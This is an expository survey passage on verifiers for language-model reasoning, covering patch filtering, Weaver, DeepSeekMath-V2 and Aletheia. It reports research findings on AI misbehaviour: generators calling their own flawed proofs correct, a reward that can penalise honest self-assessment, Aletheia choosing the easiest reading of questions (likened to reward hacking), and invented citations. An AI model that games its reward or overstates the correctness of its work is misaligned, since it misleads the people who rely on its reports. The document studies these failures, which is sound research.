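A verifier can also make a system worse by rejecting good work. Iyengar shows this with a software agent that attempted 492 issues from SWE-Bench Verified. A language model read each patch (a proposed change to the code) without running it and estimated the probability that it was correct. With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 32.5%. When the system submitted only patches with an estimate of at least 0.5, it resolved 25.1%, because the filter rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches and there was no second attempt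 to replace them.

This counts a missing patch as no better than a wrong one. Someone who has to clean up after wrong patches might still prefer the filter. But the policy that resolved the most issues was no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

Many systems avoid cut-offs and submit the candidate with the highest score. This was better than any fixed cut-off on the software issues, by 4.4 points with 16 attempts. But its success depends on a small part of the verifier's behaviour. With more candidates, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, so eventually the only thing that matters is how many of the candidates with top scores are correct. For a score s, that share is

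p g<sub>c</sub>(s) / (p g<sub>c</sub>(s) + (1 − p) g<sub>w</sub>(s))

where g<sub>c</sub>(s) and g<sub>w</sub>(s) are the densities of that score among correct and wrong candidates. This has the same form as the precision ceiling, except that the two densities take the place of t and f.

A verifier can be good on the whole and bad at the top. Suppose half of all candidates are correct, and a reward model gives them one of three marks:

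| Mark | Share of correct candidates | Share of wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 3% |
| Good | 89% | 7% |
| Poor | 10% | 90% |

If a system accepts anything marked good or better, 90% of what it accepts is correct. If it instead submits the top-scoring of ten candidates, it succeeds 80% of the time, because usually none of the ten is marked excellent. Its success rate falls to 34% with a hundred candidates and 25% with a thousand. The verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues in 2021 probably had a milder form of this problem, since their results got worse beyond about 400 candidates. Drawing enough samples turns up the rare wrong answers that the verifier overrates, even without a deliberate attempt to game the score.

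No single rule determines how many samples to draw, from which models, and how strictly to check them. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, labels a small pilot sample, typically 32 candidates per problem, estimates the rates and their correlations from it, and chooses the arrangement with the highest predicted success. On problems outside the pilot, the best version of SPLIT came within about 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting. Each fixed rule he tried fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. For example, always using the strongest model fell 12 points short on MATH, mainly because a single sample from it exceeded the smallest budgets. Three samples from a small model would have solved 36% of the problems at those budgets. That test used a simulated verifier, so the 12-point figure is less certain than the results with real verifiers. The pilot also has to resemble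 the real work. When it came from older agents, the predictions for newer ones were much too low.

### Combining weak verifiers

If extra judges repeat each other's errors, it might be better to use very different verifiers and trust some more than others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, a system that does this with 33 open reward models and LLM judges. Their accuracies vary widely, so a plain average gives bad verifiers too much influence. With plenty of labelled answers, you could learn how much weight each verifier deserves, but Weaver uses labels for only about 1% of the questions, often five to ten.

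It first converts every score into a yes or no and discards verifiers that say yes or no to nearly everything. It then estimates the error rates of the rest from how often they agree. If two verifiers err independently, the share of candidates that both accept is

p t<sub>1</sub>t<sub>2</sub> + (1 − p) f<sub>1</sub>f<sub>2</sub>

The system can count this share without knowing which candidates are correct, and the few labels give it an estimate of p. Thirty-three verifiers form 528 pairs but have only 66 unknown rates, so the system looks for the rates that best fit all the pairs. It then combines the votes by Bayes' rule. Each yes multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by that verifier's t/f, and each no multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). The system picks the candidate with the highest odds.

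The researchers tested this on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Benchmark | First answer | Majority vote | Weaver | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| Average | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% |

On average, Weaver closed most of the gap between first-answer accuracy and coverage, and slightly outperformed a single answer from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini (86.7%). Running 33 verifiers on every candidate takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score. This model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute, though its test questions came from the same benchmarks as its training questions.

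Coverage is a slightly odd target on multiple-choice questions, because a hundred varied guesses among four options will nearly always include the right one. With a hundred answers per question on GPQA Diamond, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a coverage of 95.2%, compared with 81.0% for the larger model. The smaller model probably scored higher because its answers vary more, rather than because it knows more science.

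The GPQA result is also the least secure. When Iyengar picked the candidate with the highest score in Weaver's published data, he got 86 to 93% on MATH-500, better than the roughly 81% he got with the LLM judges. On GPQA he got only about 43%, less than with a single judge call and no better than taking the first answer. It isn't clear why this is so far below the published 72%. Using at most 64 candidates instead of 100 can hardly explain a gap of 29 points. How the scores were prepared may matter more. In experiments by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, either using a standard cut-off of 0.5 or keeping the bad verifiers lowered GPQA accuracy to 52%, but the same changes lowered MATH-500 accuracy by only a few points. A user with a new kind of question would not know in advance how much these choices mattered.

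Kohli is more pessimistic about weighting in general. On his panel, the standard methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even when they could use the correct answers. But his nine judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, so there was little to gain from trusting some more than others. Weaver's verifiers differed in accuracy by around 30 points, and much of its advantage probably comes from ignoring the worst of them. Neither result suggests that weighting can fix an error that all the verifiers make.

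Weaver's formula also assumes that the verifiers err independently, so when they share a mistake, it counts that mistake several times. *FUSE* relaxes this assumption and needs no labels. If three verifiers err independently, their pattern of agreement satisfies a certain equation, and you can measure how far the verifiers depart from it without knowing any correct answers. FUSE adjusts each verifier's cut-off until the equation holds as nearly as possible, then estimates the error rates. On Weaver's data, an older method that relies on full independence did worse than a plain average in seven of ten settings. FUSE was competitive with Weaver and clearly better than a plain average, except on shortlisted problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the plain average was already about as good as any weighting could be.

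## Training verifier and generator together: DeepSeekMath-V2

If a verifier stays the same while its generator improves, it misses a growing share of the remaining errors. The obvious remedy is to keep training the verifier too. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs in ordinary language, training a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek both to write proofs and to judge them.

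Rewarding correct final answers also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach them, as with the grade-school maths verifiers of 2021, and many proof tasks have no final answer to reward. Models trained on final answers did very well in competitions where only the answer counts, but they still wrote invalid proofs. They also often accepted proofs with obvious flaws, so their judgments couldn't serve as the reward for proofs.

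### Scoring a proof

The verifier receives a problem and a proof, but no reference solution. It writes an analysis of any flaws, then gives a score. A score of 1 means the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 means it is sound overall but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 means it has a fatal error or a serious gap. A proof may not rely on a published result unless it also proves that result.

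For training data, the researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them several times. Mathematicians then scored a random sample. The verifier's reward was

R<sub>format</sub> × R<sub>score</sub>, where R<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the verifier's. R<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier gets no reward if it gives a fatally flawed proof full marks, and half the reward if its score is off by half a point.

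### Checking the verifier's objections

This reward has a loophole, because a verifier can correctly give a flawed proof 0 while complaining about a flaw that doesn't exist. To close it, mathematicians graded some of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. It checks whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score. Its rating became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

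R<sub>V</sub> = R<sub>format</sub> × R<sub>score</sub> × R<sub>meta</sub>

The average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The analyses may have improved less than the ratings suggest, because the meta-verifier that gave these ratings had also supplied the training reward.

Invented flaws matter because the final system accepts a proof with confidence only if it passes all 64 separate analyses. If each analysis of a correct proof had a 5% chance of including an invented flaw, the proof would pass all 64 less than 4% of the time. With a 1% chance, it would pass about half the time.

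### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

When the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and check it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the generator's reward. The generator writes a proof Y and then an analysis Z of that proof, with its own score s′. The verifier gives the proof a score s, and the meta-verifier rates the analysis. The reward is

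R = R<sub>format</sub> × (αR<sub>Y</sub> + βR<sub>Z</sub>)

R<sub>Z</sub> = R<sub>score</sub>(s′, s) × R<sub>meta</sub>(Z)

where R<sub>Y</sub> is simply s, α is 0.76 and β is 0.24. If the layout is right and the meta-verifier finds nothing wrong with the analysis, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
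| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A good proof always earns a higher reward than an honest admission of failure, which still earns some reward. Ignoring the middle score, the generator maximizes its expected reward by claiming that its proof is perfect whenever the verifier is more likely than not to agree.

### Labels from repeated verification

Each round of training starts with the verifier, then trains the generator from the verifier's weights. The next round's verifier starts from a model that can both write and verify proofs. As the generator improves, its errors become subtler, and a single analysis by the verifier often misses them. Proofs with such errors are the most useful for training the verifier, but they also take experts the longest to label.

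The researchers first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to work from. They noticed that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so they fully automated the labeling. For each proof, the verifier writes n independent analyses. The meta-verifier then makes m assessments of each analysis that reports a flaw, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score the proof received, that score becomes the label. If no reported flaw is confirmed, the label is 1. Otherwise, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

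Shao and colleagues don't give values for n, m and k, so this example uses 8, 5 and 2. In this example, a proof divides by x − y without ruling out that x equals y. Five analyses report no problems and score it 1. One scores it 0.5 because of a missing detail, and two score it 0 because of the division. The meta-verifier assesses each of the three analyses that report problems five times, and confirms both zeros by at least four to one. The lowest score is 0 and two valid analyses support it, so the label is 0, although a majority vote over the eight analyses would have labeled the proof correct. If the meta-verifier had confirmed only one of the zeros, the proof would have been sent to an expert or discarded. If it had rejected all three objections, the label would have been 1.

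With enough analyses, this method can detect errors that the verifier usually misses. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 64 analyses all miss it is about 0.1%. But running more analyses doesn't help if the verifier never recognises the flaw.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues write that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figures. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of a simpler method, which kept only proofs on which five verdicts from three models all agreed. They had people check samples from 30 groups of proofs, each with its own source of problems, prompting method and generator. Twelve groups failed because people disagreed with the unanimous verdicts too often. In the other 18, agreement averaged 94.3%. Agreement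 among models was therefore not enough by itself to make labels reliable, though DeepSeek's labels may be better because its method also used a meta-verifier.

### The search and its results

For hard problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report flaws, and writes improved versions. It stops when a proof passes all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, put the maximum at 64,000 model calls and 8 billion tokens per problem, or about $3,000. They seem to assume 64 new proofs per round and full-length calls, so most problems probably cost much less.

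Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) and the Putnam, an undergraduate competition in North America.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| CMO 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

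The first two results are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. Soon afterwards, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported the same IMO score for a more general model, and 102 out of 126 on the newer CMO 2025.

On 31 shortlisted IMO problems, proofs improved as the model revised them up to seven times, and the proofs it scored highest were much better than average. But DeepSeek's own verifier judged this improvement. Shao and colleagues report no ablations of the meta-verifier, the self-assessment reward or the verifier's retraining, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the results.

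### Testing the parts separately

Later studies tested some of these parts in other systems, and the results support retraining the verifier. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compared joint training with training the generator against a frozen verifier. The frozen verifier's error rate rose as the generator improved. Joint training lowered the error rate and gave better results on all five benchmarks.

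Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, found that it also helps to reward a verifier for its reasons. A verifier rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, while one rewarded for both verdicts and reasons rejected 72.1%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is only a few proofs. The meta-verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* had experts' notes on each proof, so it could also penalise the verifier for missing an error. DeepSeek's meta-verifier judges only the flaws that the verifier reports, which may be why it improved the verifier's reasons but not its verdicts.

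The reward for self-assessment may be unnecessary. For NVIDIA's entry at IMO 2026, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely copied DeepSeek's reward but dropped the self-assessment part by setting α to 1 and β to 0. The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold threshold. They didn't test a version that kept the self-assessment reward, so it might still have helped. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* found that training a model only to check its own answers made it about as good at generating them as standard training did.

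Joint training can also go wrong. *V1* (2026) trained one model both to solve problems and to compare pairs of solutions. If the model practised comparing pairs of wrong solutions, it could start to produce empty solutions, which are very easy to judge. The researchers prevented this by including at least one correct solution in every pair.

A generator can also learn from a verifier that doesn't change. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a fixed grader that had a marking scheme for each problem. Without any search, the model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, far more than other models of its size. But it had first learned from 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, so it had benefited indirectly from joint training.

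### When both halves share an error

DeepSeek's method is meant to keep the verifier ahead of the generator, so that the generator always has something left to learn. But the two share weights, and in the final search one model does both jobs, so they probably miss some of the same errors.

Suppose a proof relies on a false lemma, but the verifier accepts it and gives the proof a score of 1. If the generator also misses the error, its self-assessment reports no flaws and gives the same score. The meta-verifier accepts this self-assessment because it is prompted to treat an analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. The generator then earns the full reward of 1.00. If it had identified the false lemma and given itself 0, it would have earned only 0.76. The reward meant to encourage honest self-assessment depends on agreement with the verifier,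 so it penalises honesty when the verifier is wrong.

Automatic labelling can make this worse. If no analysis finds the false lemma, the proof gets the label 1, and training on it can make the next verifier accept similar proofs. The same proof would also pass all 64 analyses in the final search and end it. The experts' scores from earlier rounds do penalise the verifier for missing errors, but experts added no new scores in the last two rounds.

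The best evidence that such errors are uncommon is the experts' grading of the contest proofs. The model fully solved 20 of the 24 problems, and these proofs passed all 64 analyses. On the others, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs. This is impressive for a verifier without reference solutions, but the sample is small. Even if all 20 accepted proofs are correct, the true error rate among proofs the system accepts could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

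Other language models also overrate these proofs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, human graders gave DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs 61.9%, while LLM judges gave them 73.8% on average. Scoring a proof 0 whenever any judge gave it 0 lowered the judges' figure to 57.7%, which is closer to the human one.

Moshkov and colleagues tested strict acceptance rules on 300 proofs from a search much like DeepSeek's. Two versions of NVIDIA's model each gave eight verdicts on every proof, and a jury of three models from other companies decided which proofs were really correct.

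| Verdicts needed to accept | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Ratio (t/f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 18.7% | 1.1% | 17 |
| 14 of 16 | 40.6% | 17.0% | 2.4 |
| 12 of 16 | 69.1% | 25.4% | 2.7 |

Requiring unanimity rejects most correct proofs, but this does little harm in a search. A rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can still improve or submit it, while a wrongly accepted proof ends the search. The ratio of 17 is uncertain because the strict rule accepted only two proofs that the jury considered wrong. One had a minor formal defect. The other reached a conclusion that an explicit counterexample refutes, yet it had passed all 16 verdicts and eight more from a third version of the model, so requiring more votes would not have caught it.

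At IMO 2026, the system's verifier and the outside jury both estimated its score at about 32, two points too high. The excess came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. The researchers call this a shared blind spot, but it is a mild one. Four full solutions account for 28 of the 32 points, so the models gave the two flawed proofs only about four points in total.

Varying the verifier's instructions can catch some errors that repeating one prompt misses. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that judges often miss an error because they repeat the flawed step and endorse it, or invent the argument that the proof lacks. One of their prompts makes use of the second habit by asking the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair is substantial. With twelve different prompts, an open model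 identified the real error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 for the strictest single prompt. The researchers developed the prompts on these proofs, so the figure would probably be lower on new ones. Some prompts also rejected many correct proofs, so the final system had to combine several verdicts by voting.

A proof checker is a more independent source of labels. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write every step of a proof in both prose and Lean, then used Lean's verdict to label the prose. A small verifier trained on these labels marked every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, compared with 60.3% after the same training on human labels. However, a correct step can fail in Lean because the model translated it badly. When another model audited 60 steps that the system had labelled as mathematical errors, it judged 26 to be sound.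 Four leading models all mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 test proofs, which may reflect shared blind spots in some cases and wrong labels in others.

DeepSeek has since added formal checking to its own search. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a score of 120 out of 120 on Putnam 2025 for a system that uses formal verification to find gaps in informal proofs.

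## Generate, verify, revise: Aletheia on research mathematics

DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to check proofs through special training. Prompting a finished model to criticise and revise its own work would take much less compute, but researchers have disagreed for years about whether this helps.

### The case against self-checking

The graph-colouring experiment from the first section is some of the clearest evidence that it doesn't. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4 to colour 100 graphs of 10 to 17 points with a limited number of colours. GPT-4 got 16 right on the first try. When it also checked each colouring and sent itself a list of errors, for up to 15 rounds, it got one right.

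The generator produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the graphs, but the verifier never identified it as correct. In 39 of these cases, the verifier reported a nonexistent clash and the generator replaced the correct answer. The fortieth survived only because it came up in the last round. In a separate test on 500 colourings, GPT-4 accepted 5 of the 118 correct ones (4%) and 25 of the 382 wrong ones (7%), so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was right.

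When an ordinary program did the checking instead, the success rate rose to nearly 40%. The rate didn't differ significantly whether the program listed every error, named one, or just told GPT-4 to try again. Fifteen independent attempts, with the program picking out any correct one, also reached 40%. GPT-4 did act on the comments. When the program named one clash, GPT-4 fixed it 94% of the time, and when the researchers named a clash that didn't exist, GPT-4 changed its answer to fix it, also 94% of the time. So the improvement seems to have come from extra attempts and a verifier that could recognise a correct answer, and hardly at all from the content of the feedback.

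### A loop that reached gold-medal level

Two years later, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got a very different result with stronger models. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 as they were, with no extra training and no tools. Everything new was in the harness, meaning the code and prompts around the model. It has six steps:

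1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigour and tells it to present partial results if it can't find a full proof.
2. The model reviews and improves its solution. Gemini could spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning per call and nearly always ran out in step 1, so this step gave it more room to think.
3. A verifier prompt has the model go through the solution step by step and write a bug report. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a claim may be true but lacks support.
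4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and deletes objections that it finds mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution, which then goes back to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times. It rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

If a run fails, the whole procedure starts again. Steps 4 and 5 address the weakness that ruined GPT-4's colourings. The generator doesn't have to accept the verifier's objections. If it disagrees with one, its prompt instructs it to explain the disputed passage more clearly.

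The system solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 with each of the three models. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, had earlier let the same models write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

This comparison somewhat overstates how much the harness helps. Huang and Yang ran their procedure an unspecified number of times, and their first solutions to two of the problems used hints, such as a suggestion to try induction. They later solved both without hints, with more compute. MathArena ran a better test, using the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university contest held after the code's release. The system scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

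These results don't show whether feedback itself helps, since Huang and Yang didn't compare their loop with one that discards the bug reports and starts over. Moshkov and colleagues point to another system, Nomos, which did very well on the 2025 Putnam competition by generating solutions in parallel, scoring them and merging them, without using feedback to revise them. The clear change since 2023 was in the verifier. GPT-4 could not tell a correct colouring from a wrong one, while Huang and Yang report that their verifier seldom missed a critical error, although they kept no figures. They also tested it only on contest problems, and all three models failed the hardest of the six.

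### How Aletheia works

Google DeepMind built Aletheia to apply the same idea to research. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. It runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several ideas in parallel, and it has three subagents, or model instances with one role each: a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, give a flowchart of how they interact. The verifier's verdict determines what happens next:

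- If the candidate is correct, Aletheia returns it.
- If it needs minor fixes, the reviser rewrites it and the verifier checks it again.
- If it has a critical flaw, the generator starts afresh.

If the number of attempts reaches a preset limit first, Aletheia gives up.

The verifier sees the generator's final text but not the reasoning that led to it. Feng and colleagues found that a suitably prompted model, shown only the finished solution, notices flaws it missed while writing. They suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing when it doesn't know the answer, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look more probable than it should. Both explanations are guesses, and the researchers report no experiment comparing the same verifier with and without the reasoning.

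Research also requires knowledge of the literature, so Aletheia can search the web. Without search, the model often made up its references. In one case it based a whole proof about a knot on a paper that doesn't exist. Training the model extensively to use search made invented papers much rarer, though internet access alone wasn't enough to stop them. The remaining errors are harder to spot. For example, the model cited a real paper from 1976 for a "classical result" that isn't in it, which a verifier would have to read the paper to discover.

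### What giving up is worth

On the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, Aletheia scored 93%. It answered 29 of the 30 problems and scored 96% on those. A newer base model later raised the overall score to 95%. Deep Think on its own reached about 90% with the most compute the researchers tried.

FutureMath Basic, DeepMind's private set of PhD-level exercises, was much harder. Aletheia gave up on more than 40% of the exercises, but more than 82% of its answers were correct. In DeepMind's chart, Aletheia's overall score is about 46%, compared with 38% for the best Deep Think run.

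Giving up is useful because someone has to check the answers. Suppose an expert needs an hour to check each one. With Aletheia's accuracy on FutureMath Basic, the expert would spend about an hour and a quarter for every correct solution. The expert would spend more than two and a half hours with a system that answers everything and is right 38% of the time. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept a system that solves fewer problems if its answers were more reliable.

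### Seven hundred open problems

Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects in a database. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems the database then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Mathematicians, mostly from outside the relevant areas, narrowed everything the verifier approved to 27 promising candidates, which experts then examined closely.

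| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Answers approved by Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressing the intended question | 13 |

The other 12 approved answers were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. If an expert spent an hour checking each of the 212 answers, that would come to about 16 hours for each of the 13 useful results. The actual time would be longer, because confirming that a proof was correct was not the slowest part of the work.

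More than two thirds of the gradable answers to the research problems were wrong, even though the verifier had approved them, compared with fewer than a fifth on FutureMath Basic. This doesn't show that the verifier is much worse at research problems, because it approved wrong answers to a similar share of the problems Aletheia failed to solve. Excluding the 12 ambiguous cases, Aletheia returned no correct answer to 625 research problems. On 137 of these, or 22%, it returned a wrong answer that the verifier had approved. On FutureMath Basic, it failed to solve about 54 of every 100 exercises and returned a wrong answer to about 10 of those 54, or 19%.

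So the verifier seems to have let errors through at about the same rate in both cases. But Aletheia could solve nearly half of the exercises and only 9% of the Erdős problems, so wrong answers had far more chances to get through on the Erdős problems. This is the precision ceiling applied to a whole system. On a contest benchmark where the system solves 93% of the problems, accepting the same 22% of wrong answers would go almost unnoticed, because about 98% of the accepted answers would still be right. The comparison is rough, since the FutureMath figures come partly from a chart and a newer base model produced them, but it shows that a high contest score is weak evidence of a good verifier.

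The number of correct solutions the verifier rejected is unknown, because nobody graded the attempts on the other 488 problems. The study is still much more informative than the usual announcements of AI results in mathematics, which tend to mention only successes. The researchers emphasised their failure counts on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

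Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a problem that Erdős hadn't meant to pose, often a trivial one. Some problem statements were missing a condition, either because someone left it out when copying them into the database or because Erdős's own papers omitted it. More often, the statement used a technical term with several valid meanings. Bloom's site explains which conventions it uses, but the researchers hadn't given Aletheia that information.

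Problem 75 shows how hard this can be to detect. Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial question that the database had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

A better proof verifier would not fix this. If Aletheia's verifier had caught all 137 flawed answers, only 13 of the remaining 63, or 21%, would have addressed the intended question. A formal proof checker would also have accepted the other 50 if someone had formalised the statements as Aletheia interpreted them. The generator and verifier work from the same text, so if that text is wrong, the verifier can accept a valid proof that doesn't answer the intended question.

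Feng and colleagues write that when a question leaves room for interpretation, Aletheia tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even when an expert would find that reading obviously unintended. They compare this to reward hacking. Contest problems leave less room for this because they use standard definitions and organisers vet the wording.

The slowest step for the human experts was checking whether the 13 remaining solutions were new. Aletheia had itself found published solutions to five of the problems. It seems to have solved four others independently, but people later found earlier solutions. One of these problems was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team. A 1981 paper had answered another in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors realising they had solved an Erdős problem.

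That left four new results, two of which answered only part of a problem. The team had earlier counted nine, and counted five when it first published the study. Its experts thought none of the four was enough for a research paper. The most interesting one concerns whether the sums of certain fast-converging series are irrational, and it led to a more general result that mathematicians developed with Aletheia and Deep Think. The researchers conclude that many of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

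### First Proof, run by run

A test on recent, carefully stated problems avoids many of these difficulties. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) assembled ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas (intermediate results) from larger projects. They had proved each answer in about five pages or less but had not published it. They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and their solutions eight days later. They described the exercise as an experiment rather than a benchmark because it had only ten questions and no grading rules.

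Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran Aletheia twice without human intervention, using a different base model each time. After Aletheia's own verifier approved an answer, Gemini, prompted to act as a journal referee, could pass, reject or rewrite it. At least two mathematicians then assessed the answers to each problem, counting an answer as correct if it would be publishable after minor revisions.

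| Problem | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | No answer | No answer |

The researchers' main result is six problems solved out of ten. This counts a problem as solved if either of two runs solved it, and the team used its own expertise to choose a preferred answer for each problem. Run A alone gave six answers, of which four were right. Run B also gave six, of which five were right if we include the disputed one. With that answer included, 9 of the 12 answers across both runs were correct, or 75%.

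The three bad answers had passed both Aletheia's verifier and the additional referee. The referee rejected one other answer, run B's attempt at Problem 3. It also asked for changes to run A's answer to Problem 7 and rewrote it, but the rewrite still contained the fatal error.

That error concerns the Euler characteristic, a whole number you can compute for simple shapes by counting their pieces with alternating signs. If a shape has finitely many pieces and a symmetry swaps them in pairs, the number must be even. Run A's proof applied this reasoning without the finiteness condition it needs. The mathematicians who set the problem had noted this mistake in the comments they published with the solutions.

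Problem 7 also took about ten times as much computation as anything the researchers had seen Aletheia do, partly because the verifier rejected more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs accepted after many rejections are less likely to be correct, and the same may well apply to proofs.

Later models still find this mistake hard to identify. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a test of a GPT-5.4 checking agent on both runs' proofs of Problem 7. The agent was likely to object instead that the proof treats certain groups as linear, which mathematicians conventionally assume for such questions, though it isn't true in general. The researchers had to write this assumption into the problem, and remove a second argument that depended on the first, to test whether the agent could find the real error. A checker that raises the wrong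 objection may reject this bad proof, but it could reject a good one for the same reason.

The misreading of Problem 5 resembles the misreadings in the Erdős study. Run B interpreted the term "slice filtration" in an outdated sense, and experts agreed that the question was ambiguous.

Human verifiers were not fully reliable either. The team recorded nine verdicts on the two runs' answers before the deadline and later reversed three. Three experts had quickly approved run A's answer to Problem 8, but a closer reading showed that it was too sketchy. The team had guessed that run B's correct answer to Problem 7 was wrong, and it had marked a correct answer to Problem 10 as incorrect because of a miscommunication. The split over run B's answer to Problem 8 was about how much detail a proof needs, since none of the seven experts claimed to have found an error.

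OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) shows what happens without abstention. The company submitted attempts at all ten problems by an internal model, with some human guidance, and considers five likely to be correct. It initially thought the same of its answer to Problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the official comments. Anyone who wanted to use the proofs had to work out which ones were correct. But OpenAI's five include Problems 4 and 6, for which both runs of Aletheia returned no solution. Aletheia's failure to return a solution is therefore weak evidence that a problem is beyond current models.

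### How much the loop adds

To see how much Aletheia's design contributes, Feng and colleagues gave the 13 Erdős problems to Deep Think, running on the same base model. Deep Think solved 8 of them, using about twice as much compute per problem as Aletheia.

The comparison overstates Aletheia's advantage because it includes only the 13 problems Aletheia had solved. Aletheia was therefore bound to score 13 out of 13, though a second run might well have missed a few. The other 687 problems may also include some that Deep Think could solve and Aletheia couldn't.

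Four of Deep Think's five failures were on the five problems for which Aletheia had found a published solution. Deep Think solved seven of the other eight problems, which Aletheia had answered itself. Much of the gap may therefore come from Aletheia's skill at searching the literature, and little from verification and revision. Feng and colleagues don't say whether Deep Think could search the web in this test.

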